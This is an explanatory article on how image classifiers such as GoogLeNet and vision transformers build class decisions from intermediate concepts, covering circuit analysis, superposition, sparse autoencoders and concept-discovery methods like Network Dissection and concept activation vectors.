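# How image classifiers assemble class decisions from intermediate concepts

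## From pixels to a class score

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and outputs a score for every name on a fixed list, such as "tennis ball" or "freight car". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps called layers. The constants in these steps, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. The photograph enters as a grid of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel, so a colour image 224 pixels on a side has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called its activations, and the last layer outputs the scores. The two dominant designs, the convolutional network and the vision transformer, differ in how they get from pixels to the final layer, but their final layers work in almost the same way.

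### ImageNet

Most of the networks that researchers have studied in this field learned from ImageNet. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), the collection dates from 2009 and follows WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy of meanings. The commonly used subset, ImageNet-1k, comes from the 2012 round of an annual competition and has 1,000 classes. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, with another 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. They gathered candidate images through search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each one contained the object. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

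No class on the list contains another, so the list has 120 dog breeds instead of a single "dog" class. Even breeds as similar as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog are separate classes. "Car" also covers several classes. An account of how a network recognises dogs is therefore about many classes, or about something in the middle layers that many breeds share. By contrast, Granny Smith, jay and freight car are each a single class with its own score. Each image has only one label, even if it shows several things, and training does not stop a network from using whatever tends to appear beside the labelled object.

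The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of validation images on which the right class gets the highest score. *MAPS* (2026), a study of 20 standard networks, lists 56.5% for AlexNet (2012), 69.8% for GoogLeNet (2014), 81.1% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and 84.1% for ConvNeXt-Base, a later convolutional network. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a transformer trained only on ImageNet-1k. GoogLeNet, the network that interpretability researchers know best, is therefore an older network that misclassifies about 30% of the images.

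### Convolutional networks

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes, layer by layer, GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, which won the 2014 competition. The first layer is a convolution with 64 filters, each a block of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. The network lays a filter over a 7 × 7 patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight at the same position, and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter by two pixels and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives a large sum at a vertical edge that is bright on the left and dark on the right.

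A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, follows every convolution. It keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of pixels, and extra layers would add nothing.

Each filter produces a 112 × 112 map of activations, called a channel. The next layer's filters span all 64 channels, so they can respond to combinations of edges and colours, and later layers combine these responses in turn. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) depicts a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. Strictly, a neuron is one cell of the cube, but researchers often use "neuron" for the whole channel because the same filter computes every cell in it. Using the same filter at every position is the defining feature of a convolutional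 network. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* derives it from two requirements: a layer should work on local patches, and shifting the input should shift the output. Convolution is the only linear operation that meets both.

Between some layers, GoogLeNet applies max pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each small window and halves the grid's width and height. This shrinks the grid from 112 × 112 to 7 × 7, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 1,024. Most of the layers form "Inception modules", which run 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters side by side and stack their outputs. Researchers call the nine modules mixed3a to mixed5b.

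The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input image that can influence it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a formula for its width. The width is 1 plus a term for each layer, which is the filter width minus one, multiplied by the product of all earlier strides (a stride is the number of cells the filter moves at each step). Where paths run in parallel, the formula uses the one with the widest field. With GoogLeNet's filter sizes and strides, the width is 7 pixels after the first convolution, 91 after mixed3b and 235 after mixed4b, which is wider than the image. These widths are upper limits, because pixels near the centre of the field have many more routes to the activation than pixels at its rim. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues,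 2017) found that the influence falls off in a bell shape and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field. A mid-layer activation in GoogLeNet therefore depends mostly on one part of the image, even though the whole image can influence it.

### Vision transformers

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as they could. Their ViT-B/16 cuts a 224-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels on a side. It flattens each patch into a list of numbers and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to produce a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. To each token it adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. It also puts an extra token, the class (CLS) token, at the front of the sequence. This token starts out the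 same for every image, and the network classifies the image from the token's final state. The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block.

Attention moves information between tokens. A ViT-B/16 layer has 12 attention heads, and each head computes three short vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens, converts the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values. If the CLS token's query matches the keys of patches that show an ear, it receives mostly information about the ear. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units, passes each through GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and maps the results back to 768 numbers.

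The attention and MLP blocks each add their output to the token's vector instead of overwriting it, and this running sum is the residual stream. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) write it as an equation for vision transformers, in which the stream at the next layer equals the stream at the current layer plus the outputs of every attention head and the MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the consequences for language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and the same algebra applies to vision transformers. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a much later layer can use an early layer's output directly. The final CLS vector is its starting value plus everything the blocks added to it, and a researcher can split it into those parts.

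Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged basis. If we rotated its coordinates and made the matching rotation in every matrix that uses the stream, the outputs would stay the same. A single coordinate therefore need not mean anything. The hidden units inside an MLP are more likely to be individually meaningful, because GELU acts on each of them separately.

In a vision transformer, a token's receptive field is the whole image from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head gathers information. Some heads in the lowest layers already covered most of the image, while others attended mostly to nearby patches, and the average distance grew with depth. A token's position is therefore a weaker guide to its content than position is in a convolutional network. By the middle layers, a token that began as a patch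 of grass may hold information about a dog elsewhere in the image.

### Concepts as neurons, directions and clusters

In this field, a concept is a visual pattern that a layer's activations represent. It can be a single neuron, such as a channel that responds to floppy ears, or more generally a direction in the layer's activation space. At any one position, the 512 channels of GoogLeNet's mixed4c layer give 512 numbers, which form a point in a 512-dimensional space. Each neuron is one axis of that space, and a direction is a weighted sum of the axes with fixed weights. For example, if a "brown fur" direction gives a brown neuron a weight of 0.6 and a fur neuron a weight of 0.8, and their activations are 2 and 1, the concept's strength is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

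*Feature Visualization* (2017) shows why combinations of neurons are worth considering. The paper's method adjusts an image step by step until it strongly activates a chosen part of GoogLeNet. An image made for the sum of a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron showed a black and white mosaic. Another neuron was polysemantic, responding to cats, foxes and car bodies, so it is a poor match for any one concept. Random directions in activation space sometimes looked meaningful too, but less often than individual neurons did, so the neurons are not arbitrary directions.

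The third form is a cluster, a group of activation vectors that lie close together. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) took one activation vector from each of a million images, arranged the vectors on a map by similarity and averaged the neighbours. The map for layer mixed4c had regions for animal heads, fur, legs on various kinds of ground, text and round fruit. Automatic methods for finding such concepts differ a good deal in what they pick out.

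People name the concepts, whatever form they take, and one name can cover several detectors. GoogLeNet, for example, has several "floppy ear" detectors, which appear to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in its surroundings.

### The final weighted sum

At the top of GoogLeNet, the network averages each of the 1,024 channels of mixed5b over its 49 positions. This step, global average pooling, comes from *Network In Network* (2013). It leaves 1,024 numbers to describe the image. Each class has its own weight for each of these numbers, and its raw score, or logit, is a weighted sum:

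logit = (activation 1 × weight 1) + (activation 2 × weight 2) + … + bias

Each class has its own constant bias. ViT-B/16 computes its logits the same way from the 768 numbers of its final CLS token, after rescaling them to a standard range. Each logit is exactly this sum, so we can calculate how much each activation contributed to it. GoogLeNet averages each activation over 49 positions, so we can also divide its contribution among those positions.

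*Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers froze DINOv3-B/16, a network trained without class labels, and fitted a single linear layer on top. It reached 83.6% accuracy on ImageNet. A linear layer can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so the frozen layers must already have arranged the images in a way that lets such sums separate the classes.

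The network turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results for all classes. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them.

In an invented example with two classes, an image gives an activation of 2 for "green" and 3 for "round", and both biases are zero.

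| | Activation | Weight, Granny Smith | Weight, tennis ball | Added to Granny Smith | Added to tennis ball | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Round | 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Logit | | | | 5.4 | 4.3 | 1.1 |

Granny Smith's score is 1.1 higher than tennis ball's, and e^1.1 is about 3, so Granny Smith gets about three times the probability, or about 75% of their combined probability. Including the other 998 classes would lower both probabilities without changing their ratio.

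Roundness added most to the Granny Smith logit, 3.0 against 2.4 for greenness. But roundness added nearly as much to the tennis ball logit, so greenness accounted for 0.8 of Granny Smith's lead of 1.1 and roundness for only 0.3. Either concept can be the correct answer to why the network chose Granny Smith, depending on whether the question is about the evidence for that class or the evidence for it over a particular rival. An explanation that doesn't name the rival can easily present one as the other. Probabilities can also mislead, since a class's probability can rise without any new evidence for it. If the tennis ball logit fell by 1, Granny Smith's probability would rise from 75% to 89% with its own logit still at 5.4.

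### Gradients and ablations

Two tools, the gradient and the gradient times the activation, measure such contributions anywhere in a network. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one activation changes slightly and the others in its layer stay fixed. The gradient of the Granny Smith logit with respect to green equals the weight, 1.2, so raising green from 2 to 2.1 raises the logit by 0.12. The gradient alone would rank green above round, whose gradient is only 1.0. Multiplying each gradient by its activation gives the contributions in the table, 2.4 for green and 3.0 for round.

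In an ablation, a researcher removes a component or concept, or replaces it with a neutral value, and runs the rest of the network again. Setting green to zero gives logits of 3.0 and 2.7 and lowers Granny Smith's share to 57%. Setting round to zero instead gives logits of 2.4 and 1.6 and a share of 69%. The size of the effect depends on the neutral value. If a typical image has a greenness of 1, replacing the 2 with 1 rather than zero lowers the share only to 67%. Żukowska and colleagues take their replacement values from a second version of the photograph, in which software has replaced the object with a plausible background.

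At the last layer, an activation times its gradient equals the drop in the logit when one sets that activation to zero. In earlier layers, the two measures can differ because ReLUs and other nonlinearities lie between the activation and the logit. For example, suppose a neuron computes green plus round minus 4, followed by a ReLU. For the same image, where green is 2 and round is 3, its output is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1. The gradient is 1 for each input, so activation times gradient credits green with 2 and round with 3, a total of 5 for an output of 1. Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so ablation credits each with 1. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses activation times gradient for hidden layers and acknowledges that it is an approximation. In an announcement of that work, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) give an example of the links it is meant to trace, in which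 GoogLeNet detects a floppy ear and this raises the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle".

In the apple example, green and round were given. In a real network, all the layers below the final sum produce such concepts, and what reaches the sum may already be close to a finished class. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* shows this for GoogLeNet's "fireboat" class. At mixed5b, where the sum takes place, the activations that support the class align closely with it. Three modules earlier, at mixed4d, they fall into separate groups for windows, cranes and water, and the windows on their own count more towards "streetcar" than towards "fireboat". The last layer's weights show exactly how the network adds up its final quantities, but not how it built them.

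## How one network builds dog heads and cars from parts

In March 2020, a team at OpenAI published *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an attempt to read those earlier steps from a network's weights. The team studied GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which was then six years old. They spent thousands of hours on single neurons and the weights between them, while most interpretability research aimed at a simple account of a whole network's behaviour.

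They organised the work around three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks and that people can understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, known as universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They use "feature" to mean a concept represented as a direction, often a single neuron, and "circuit" to mean a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weights between them.

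Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and stated them strongly on purpose. They cited the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Modern biology kept two of them, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

### Reading a weight by its position

A 5 × 5 filter has 25 weights for each channel in the layer below, one for each position in a patch. Activity in the earlier neuron excites the later one where the weight is positive and inhibits it where the weight is negative. The 25 weights therefore map where one pattern must lie relative to another.

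Suppose a car neuron has a 3 × 3 filter. Its weights for "wheel" are 1 along the bottom row, −1 along the top row and 0 in between. Its weights for "car window" are reversed, with 1 along the top row and −1 along the bottom. A photograph with two wheels at the bottom and one car window at the top, each with an activation of 1, gives 2 + 1 = 3. The same photograph upside down gives −2 − 1 = −3, which the ReLU turns into zero. If every weight were 1, both photographs would give 3, and the neuron would respond to these car parts in any arrangement.

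We can read such a map only if we know what the neurons at both ends respond to. In the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compared the task to reading a computer program whose variables have no names. The team used feature visualisations, which are images optimised to excite one neuron, in place of names.

Many of InceptionV1's 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters follow a set of 1 × 1 filters that reduces the number of channels. The team multiplied the two sets of weights together and displayed the product. The resulting maps are approximate because they leave out the ReLU between the two sets.

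### From lines to curves

A family of neurons in layer mixed3b responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. They respond slightly more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour.

The network's first layer consists mostly of filters for edges and colour contrasts. The next layers join edges into lines and small curves, and by mixed3a the network has early curve detectors. A full curve detector in mixed3b takes its main input from these early curve detectors and from line detectors. The weights from an early detector to a full detector of the same orientation are positive along an arc and zero or slightly negative around it. The full detector thus adds up evidence that a short piece of curve runs in the right direction at each point along the arc. Early detectors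 for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the full detector's activation.

Full curve detectors with different orientations share the same pattern of weights, rotated to match each orientation. Olah and colleagues call this an equivariant circuit. Because of it, explaining one curve detector largely explains the others. Neurons in the next layer use the curves to detect more complex shapes, such as circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.

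### Dog heads facing left and right

The dog-head circuit spans four layers. Over three of them, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. At each step, the neurons in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the contrast between the two directions. Finally, another set of neurons takes positive input from both pathways and responds to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

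The position of the parts matters at every stage. A neuron for a right-facing head with a neck responds to the head only if it is on the correct side of the neck. When the pathways join, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts meet at the same point.

A neuron that simply added up eyes, fur and snouts anywhere in its patch would also respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced the more elaborate two-pathway solution. They also found more direct connections from parts of the head to the later detectors, so the two pathways are not the only route.

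They argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights are edited. In the talk, Olah reported one such edit, in which removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. This result is stronger evidence than the weights alone because it connects a mid-layer neuron to the network's final answers.

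### Cars and superposition

A neuron in mixed4c detects cars. It has positive weights for car windows at the top of the patch and for wheels at the bottom, much as in the invented example. It also takes input from a car body detector.

In the next layer, the network has no dedicated car neuron and spreads the car over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that the network stores a concept as a combination of neurons that also serve other concepts. The network had already separated dogs from cars in mixed4c, so they suggest that mixing them is useful because it frees neurons for other work.

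A later layer could undo the mixing, as in this invented example. Four neurons each respond to a different breed of dog with an activation of 3, and a car gives all four an activation of 1. A later neuron can detect cars by adding the four activations and subtracting 3, which gives 1 for a car and 0 for any one of the dogs. Another can detect the first breed by subtracting the second activation from the first, which gives 3 for that breed and 0 for a car. But if a dog of that breed sits beside a car, the four activations total 7, and the car neuron outputs 4 instead of 1. The scheme works as long as dogs and cars seldom appear together.

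A network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons if a little interference between them is acceptable. A layer of 512 neurons has at most 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated patterns. The team's main example is neuron 55 in mixed4e, which *Feature Visualization* had described in 2017. It fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualisations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

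Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, directly tested whether a hidden shared property explains why one filter in AlexNet responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. For each group of images, they removed as many connections as they could while preserving the filter's response to that group. The connections kept for terriers did not preserve the response to cylinders, as they would have if both groups had excited the filter through one shared property. The two sets of connections overlapped in the first layer, where the network detects edges and similar patterns, and then diverged. When the researchers split the images at random instead, the two sets were nearly the same. These results support the view that the filter combines two separate computations. However, the researchers had trained this AlexNet with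 a penalty that pushes groups of weights towards zero, which may make computations easier to separate than in an ordinary network.

### Seven kinds of evidence

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve detectors really detect curves. The table below lists each argument and what it would take to make it for a dog-head detector.

| Evidence | For a curve detector | For a dog-head detector |
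|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Images optimised to excite the neuron show curves | Just as practical |
| Dataset examples | Photographs that excite it strongly contain curves in the expected orientation, and weaker ones contain poorer curves | Just as practical |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves excite it near its orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly | Possible with a 3D model of a dog's head |
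| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, the neuron fades and the neuron for the next orientation takes over | Needs controlled views of a head from many angles |
| How the network builds it | The weights from earlier layers spell out a way to find curves | Practical once the earlier neurons are understood |
| How the network uses it | Later neurons for circles and spirals take input from it | Practical once the later neurons are understood |
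| Handwritten circuit | Weights set by hand produce similar behaviour | Needs hand-set weights for many more neurons and layers |

The first two arguments complement each other. Everything in an optimised image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the image shows a cause rather than a correlation. Photographs show how the neuron behaves in practice and may reveal a second kind of image that also excites it. Olah and colleagues considered this pair a strong argument even for the dog-head detector. They also expected the last three arguments, which rest on circuits, to remain easy to apply to high-level concepts. That is plausible for reading the weights in and out of a neuron, but less so for rebuilding a neuron by hand, because even the curve detectors took hundreds of neurons over five layers. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) filled in those weights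 with a small program and found that the handmade neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

A second cause of firing remains possible, but Olah and colleagues concluded from the seven arguments that any such cause must be rare or weak.

### Objections

The published circuits are hand-picked, and three good examples are weak evidence about the other neurons. After thousands of hours of study, the researchers believed that the typical neuron is understandable, or that some other direction is if the neuron isn't. Olah said in a talk that the team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. The early layers hold only about 1,000 neurons, so the team understood about a quarter of the rest. The claim was therefore much better supported for the early layers, which contain curves, than for the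 later layers, which contain dog heads and cars.

The diagrams also leave out most of the weights. Olah and colleagues acknowledged a long tail of small connections that they could not explain, though they saw no sign of a second way to trigger the curve detectors. Hamblin and colleagues saw the same problem in the car circuit. Its diagram includes car windows, wheels and car bodies but ignores every other connection into the neuron. It does not show how much of the neuron's behaviour would remain without those connections, or how the network built its wheel detector.

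To test the objection, they scored each connection between two channels by the size of its activation times its gradient, removed the lowest-scoring ones and compared the neuron's activations before and after on 2,000 images. They did this for 60 randomly chosen filters in each of several networks, including Inception. One AlexNet filter had 12,864 connections leading to it, and keeping 13 of them was enough to give activations closely correlated with the originals. For other filters, the correlation fell quickly as connections were removed. So a small diagram can be nearly complete, but each one needs its own test, and the random sample does not show whether the car neuron's diagram is nearly complete.

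The 13-connection circuit also showed that visualisations can mislead. The filter's optimised image suggested a complicated pattern, but the strongest connections mostly detected a magenta dot to the right of centre.

A "dog head" neuron might instead respond to a fur texture that merely accompanies dogs, and Olah and colleagues noted that researchers lacked clear language for the difference between such a neuron and a true object detector. Olah considered neuron 409 in mixed4b, which could be a snout detector with a large receptive field or a detector of fur found only on heads. Its visualisation combines snout, eyes and fur in the overall structure of a head. The position-dependent weights of the head-and-neck neurons also suggest that the arrangement of parts matters. An image built for maximum activation shows that the arrangement helps, but it does not show how strongly the neuron would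 respond to fur alone or how much the final decision relies on shape. Researchers test the reliance on shape by altering the texture or layout of photographs.

### Universality

Olah and colleagues had only what they called anecdotal evidence for universality. They had seen curve detectors in four convolutional networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The same networks had detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse detail, which help to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. They suspected that universality was true, but could not tell whether these features were typical.

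Similar activations in two networks are weak evidence that they have learned the same feature, because a fur detector in one and a dog-body detector in the other would often fire for the same photographs. A proper test would be to find matching features across several layers of several networks, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects those features within each network.

Later research has found the features in other models. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors covering all angles in the second layer of a vision transformer. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) splits the representations of 162 vision models into interpretable dimensions and measures how consistently each one recurs. Many recur repeatedly, but the paper describes the convergence as far from complete.

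There is less evidence that circuits are universal. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) explains that networks with similar final representations may not have reached them through similar steps. To sort objects by shape and colour, one network could extract shape first and another colour first, and both could end up with the same representation. The paper leaves open whether networks also converge in their steps.

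### Sparse features in the same network

If superposition spreads concepts across many neurons, a method that looks for combinations of neurons should find more concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns to represent a layer's activations using a few active units from a large dictionary. Each unit, called a sparse feature, has its own direction in activation space. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. The known curve neurons didn't cover some orientations. Some sparse features closely matched these neurons, and others detected curves at several of the missing orientations.

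The method also separated some mixed neurons. One neuron in mixed3b responds to boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. The "double curve" neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active units. The double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened, as expected if the neuron combined two concepts. Gorton presents these as seemingly typical examples, not as a systematic test.

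The early researchers sorted neurons into families by hand. Gorton found in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) that an automatic method largely recovers those families in mixed3b. The method learns a dictionary from the activations for each image in 16 rotations and their mirror images, so each entry records how a concept's activations change as the image turns. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature did so after half a turn.

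Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on mixed4a to mixed4e, which include the layers with dog and car features. In one of the resulting circuits, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed an animal-face feature in mixed4c, which feeds features for fluffy white fur and dog legs in mixed4d. This circuit resembles the dog-head circuit because it also combines two directions, though it uses different units. However, Bozoukov elsewhere describes the middle feature as animals near the bottom of the image, so its label is uncertain. The examples are of animals, so they do not show whether the method can recover the car feature from the dog neurons.

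Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) question whether single directions are the right units for curves. In *Structuring Sparsity*, they trained a model whose units are blocks, groups of directions that switch on together. One block responded to curves of every orientation. As a drawn curve rotated through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop in activation space. About 59% of its variation repeated once per turn, 18% twice and 12% three times. The part that repeats twice is the same for a curve and its 180-degree rotation. Fel and colleagues say this explains why some curve neurons respond at two opposite orientations.

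On this view, the curve neurons and Gorton's sparse features are both slices of one continuous pattern, and the number of curve detectors depends on how finely a method slices it. The layer also represents the curves that seemed to lack detectors, which fall between the ones its neurons detect. The network still computes each neuron from the weights that Olah and colleagues read, but the claim that a concept is a single direction has to change. Fel and colleagues tested InceptionV1 only on curves, so it remains open whether left-facing and right-facing dog heads are also parts of one continuous pattern.

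## Finding the concepts in a layer

Naming neurons one at a time by eye, as Olah and colleagues did, is slow and misses any concept that a layer spreads over several neurons. Researchers have since developed more systematic methods, which all start from one layer's activations for many images. Depending on the method, the concepts come from a labelled dataset, a person's examples or the activations themselves.

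### Matching neurons to labelled images

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each neuron a name from a fixed list. Its input is a collection of photographs in which people have outlined each concept, such as "head", pixel by pixel. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe the procedure. The method runs the photographs through the network and records the neuron's map of activations. It keeps only the cells above a threshold, enlarges the resulting mask to the size of the photograph and compares it with the outline. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), taken over all the photographs of the concept together:

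IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the outline) ÷ (pixels in either one)

Suppose a neuron's masks cover 5,000 pixels, the outlined heads cover 6,000, and 3,000 pixels lie in both. Then 8,000 pixels lie in at least one, and the IoU is 3,000 ÷ 8,000 = 0.375. If this is above a chosen cut-off, the method labels the neuron a head detector.

The output is a list of neurons, each with a concept name and a score. The method typically fails when a neuron responds to something outside the predefined list of concepts, because that concept can't appear in the output however clear the response is. Outlining more concepts by hand is slow and expensive. A single name also describes a polysemantic neuron poorly. Lee and colleagues report two extensions that address this. One allows logical combinations of concepts, such as "water or river, but not blue", and reaches higher IoU scores. The other matches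 a concept to a weighted combination of neurons, which represents it better than a single neuron does.

A later method, CLIP-Dissect, does not need outlines. It uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space so that a program can measure how well they match. CLIP-Dissect collects the images that activate a neuron most strongly and picks the word that best matches them from a list of 20,000 common English words. This list is much longer, but the method still cannot name a concept that has no common English word.

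### Training a direction on chosen examples

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let a person define a concept by example. To find "striped" in a layer, someone gathers photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. A linear classifier then learns to tell the two sets apart by comparing a weighted sum of the layer's activations with a threshold. Its weights are the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the layer's activation space that points from the random photographs towards the striped ones. In one experiment, the researchers used only 30 photographs per concept.

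Any set of photographs produces a CAV, even a random one. Kim and colleagues flatten a convolutional layer into one list, so GoogLeNet's mixed4c gives 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 numbers per photograph. With so many numbers and only 60 photographs, a linear classifier can almost always separate any 30 from the other 30, whatever they show. High accuracy on the training photographs is therefore no evidence that a CAV represents a concept, so the researchers measured accuracy on held-out photographs. They also trained each CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different random photographs, and kept a concept only if its measured influence on the class was consistent across runs. This check ruled out "dotted" CAVs in mixed4a that had seemed important for the zebra class.

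A CAV also reflects whatever else its examples have in common. When the researchers trained one on photographs of chief executives and used it to rank photographs of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because of suits and ties. This is useful for spotting bias in a set of examples, but it also means that the name a person gives a CAV may not describe what it detects.

Even when the word fits, the classifier is separate from the network, so it may find information that the network never uses, as Lee and colleagues point out for classifiers of this kind. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues, 2025) adds that CAVs are sensitive to the choice of layer and often rely on the assumption that a straight boundary separates the concept from everything else.

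### Clustering and factorising activations

Network Dissection and CAVs find only concepts that someone has chosen in advance. ACE, a method from 2019, instead takes photographs of a single class, cuts each one into segments of several sizes, and clusters the segments by their activations. For a car class, one cluster might contain wheels and another stretches of road. The clusters have no names, so a person has to look through each one to decide what it shows. They can also serve as the examples for training CAVs.

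Ordinary clustering puts each segment into exactly one group, so a piece of a Granny Smith, which is both green and round, must go with either the green things or the round things. Non-negative matrix factorisation lets it belong to both. It finds a small number of concepts, and a strength for each concept in each image patch, so that the weighted sums of the concepts approximate the real activations. All values in the concepts and strengths are zero or positive.

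In a hypothetical layer of three neurons, a patch showing a leaf gives the activations (3, 3, 0), an orange gives (0, 2, 2) and a Granny Smith apple gives (2, 3, 1). Two concepts account for all three patches: "green" is (1, 1, 0) and "round" is (0, 1, 1). The leaf is 3 × green, the orange is 2 × round, and the apple is 2 × green + 1 × round. The middle neuron responds to both concepts and has an activation of 3 for both the leaf and the apple, so its activation alone can't distinguish them. The factorisation distinguishes them because only the apple has a "round" component.

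CRAFT, a method from 2023, finds concepts in this way and uses them to explain predictions. Chorna and colleagues describe it as combining non-negative matrix factorisation with recursive extraction. As with clustering, the concepts come without names, and the researcher must choose how many to extract. Choosing too few merges unrelated patterns, and choosing too many splits a single pattern into fragments. This factorisation also requires non-negative activations. A ReLU guarantees them in a convolutional network, but the residual stream of a vision transformer contains negative values.

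### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can handle negative activations, and its dictionary can hold thousands of concepts because it uses only a few of them at a time. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses the TopK version, which consists of two equations:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is one token's vector in the residual stream, and b is a learned offset. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per sparse feature and turns x into one score per feature. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, which gives z. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its score, plus b. For example, if k is 2 and four features score 4, 0.5, 3 and −1, then z is (4, 0, 3, 0), and x̂ is 4 times the first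 direction plus 3 times the third plus b.

Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂. Some features drop out of the top k for every input and stop learning. To revive them, the researchers added a second term to the loss, weighted by 1/32, that trains these dead features to predict what the active ones missed. They accepted an autoencoder only if its squared error was below 15% of the squared size of the activations. Deeper layers generally needed more active features or a larger dictionary to meet this limit, although the last two layers needed less. The part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct may also contain concepts.

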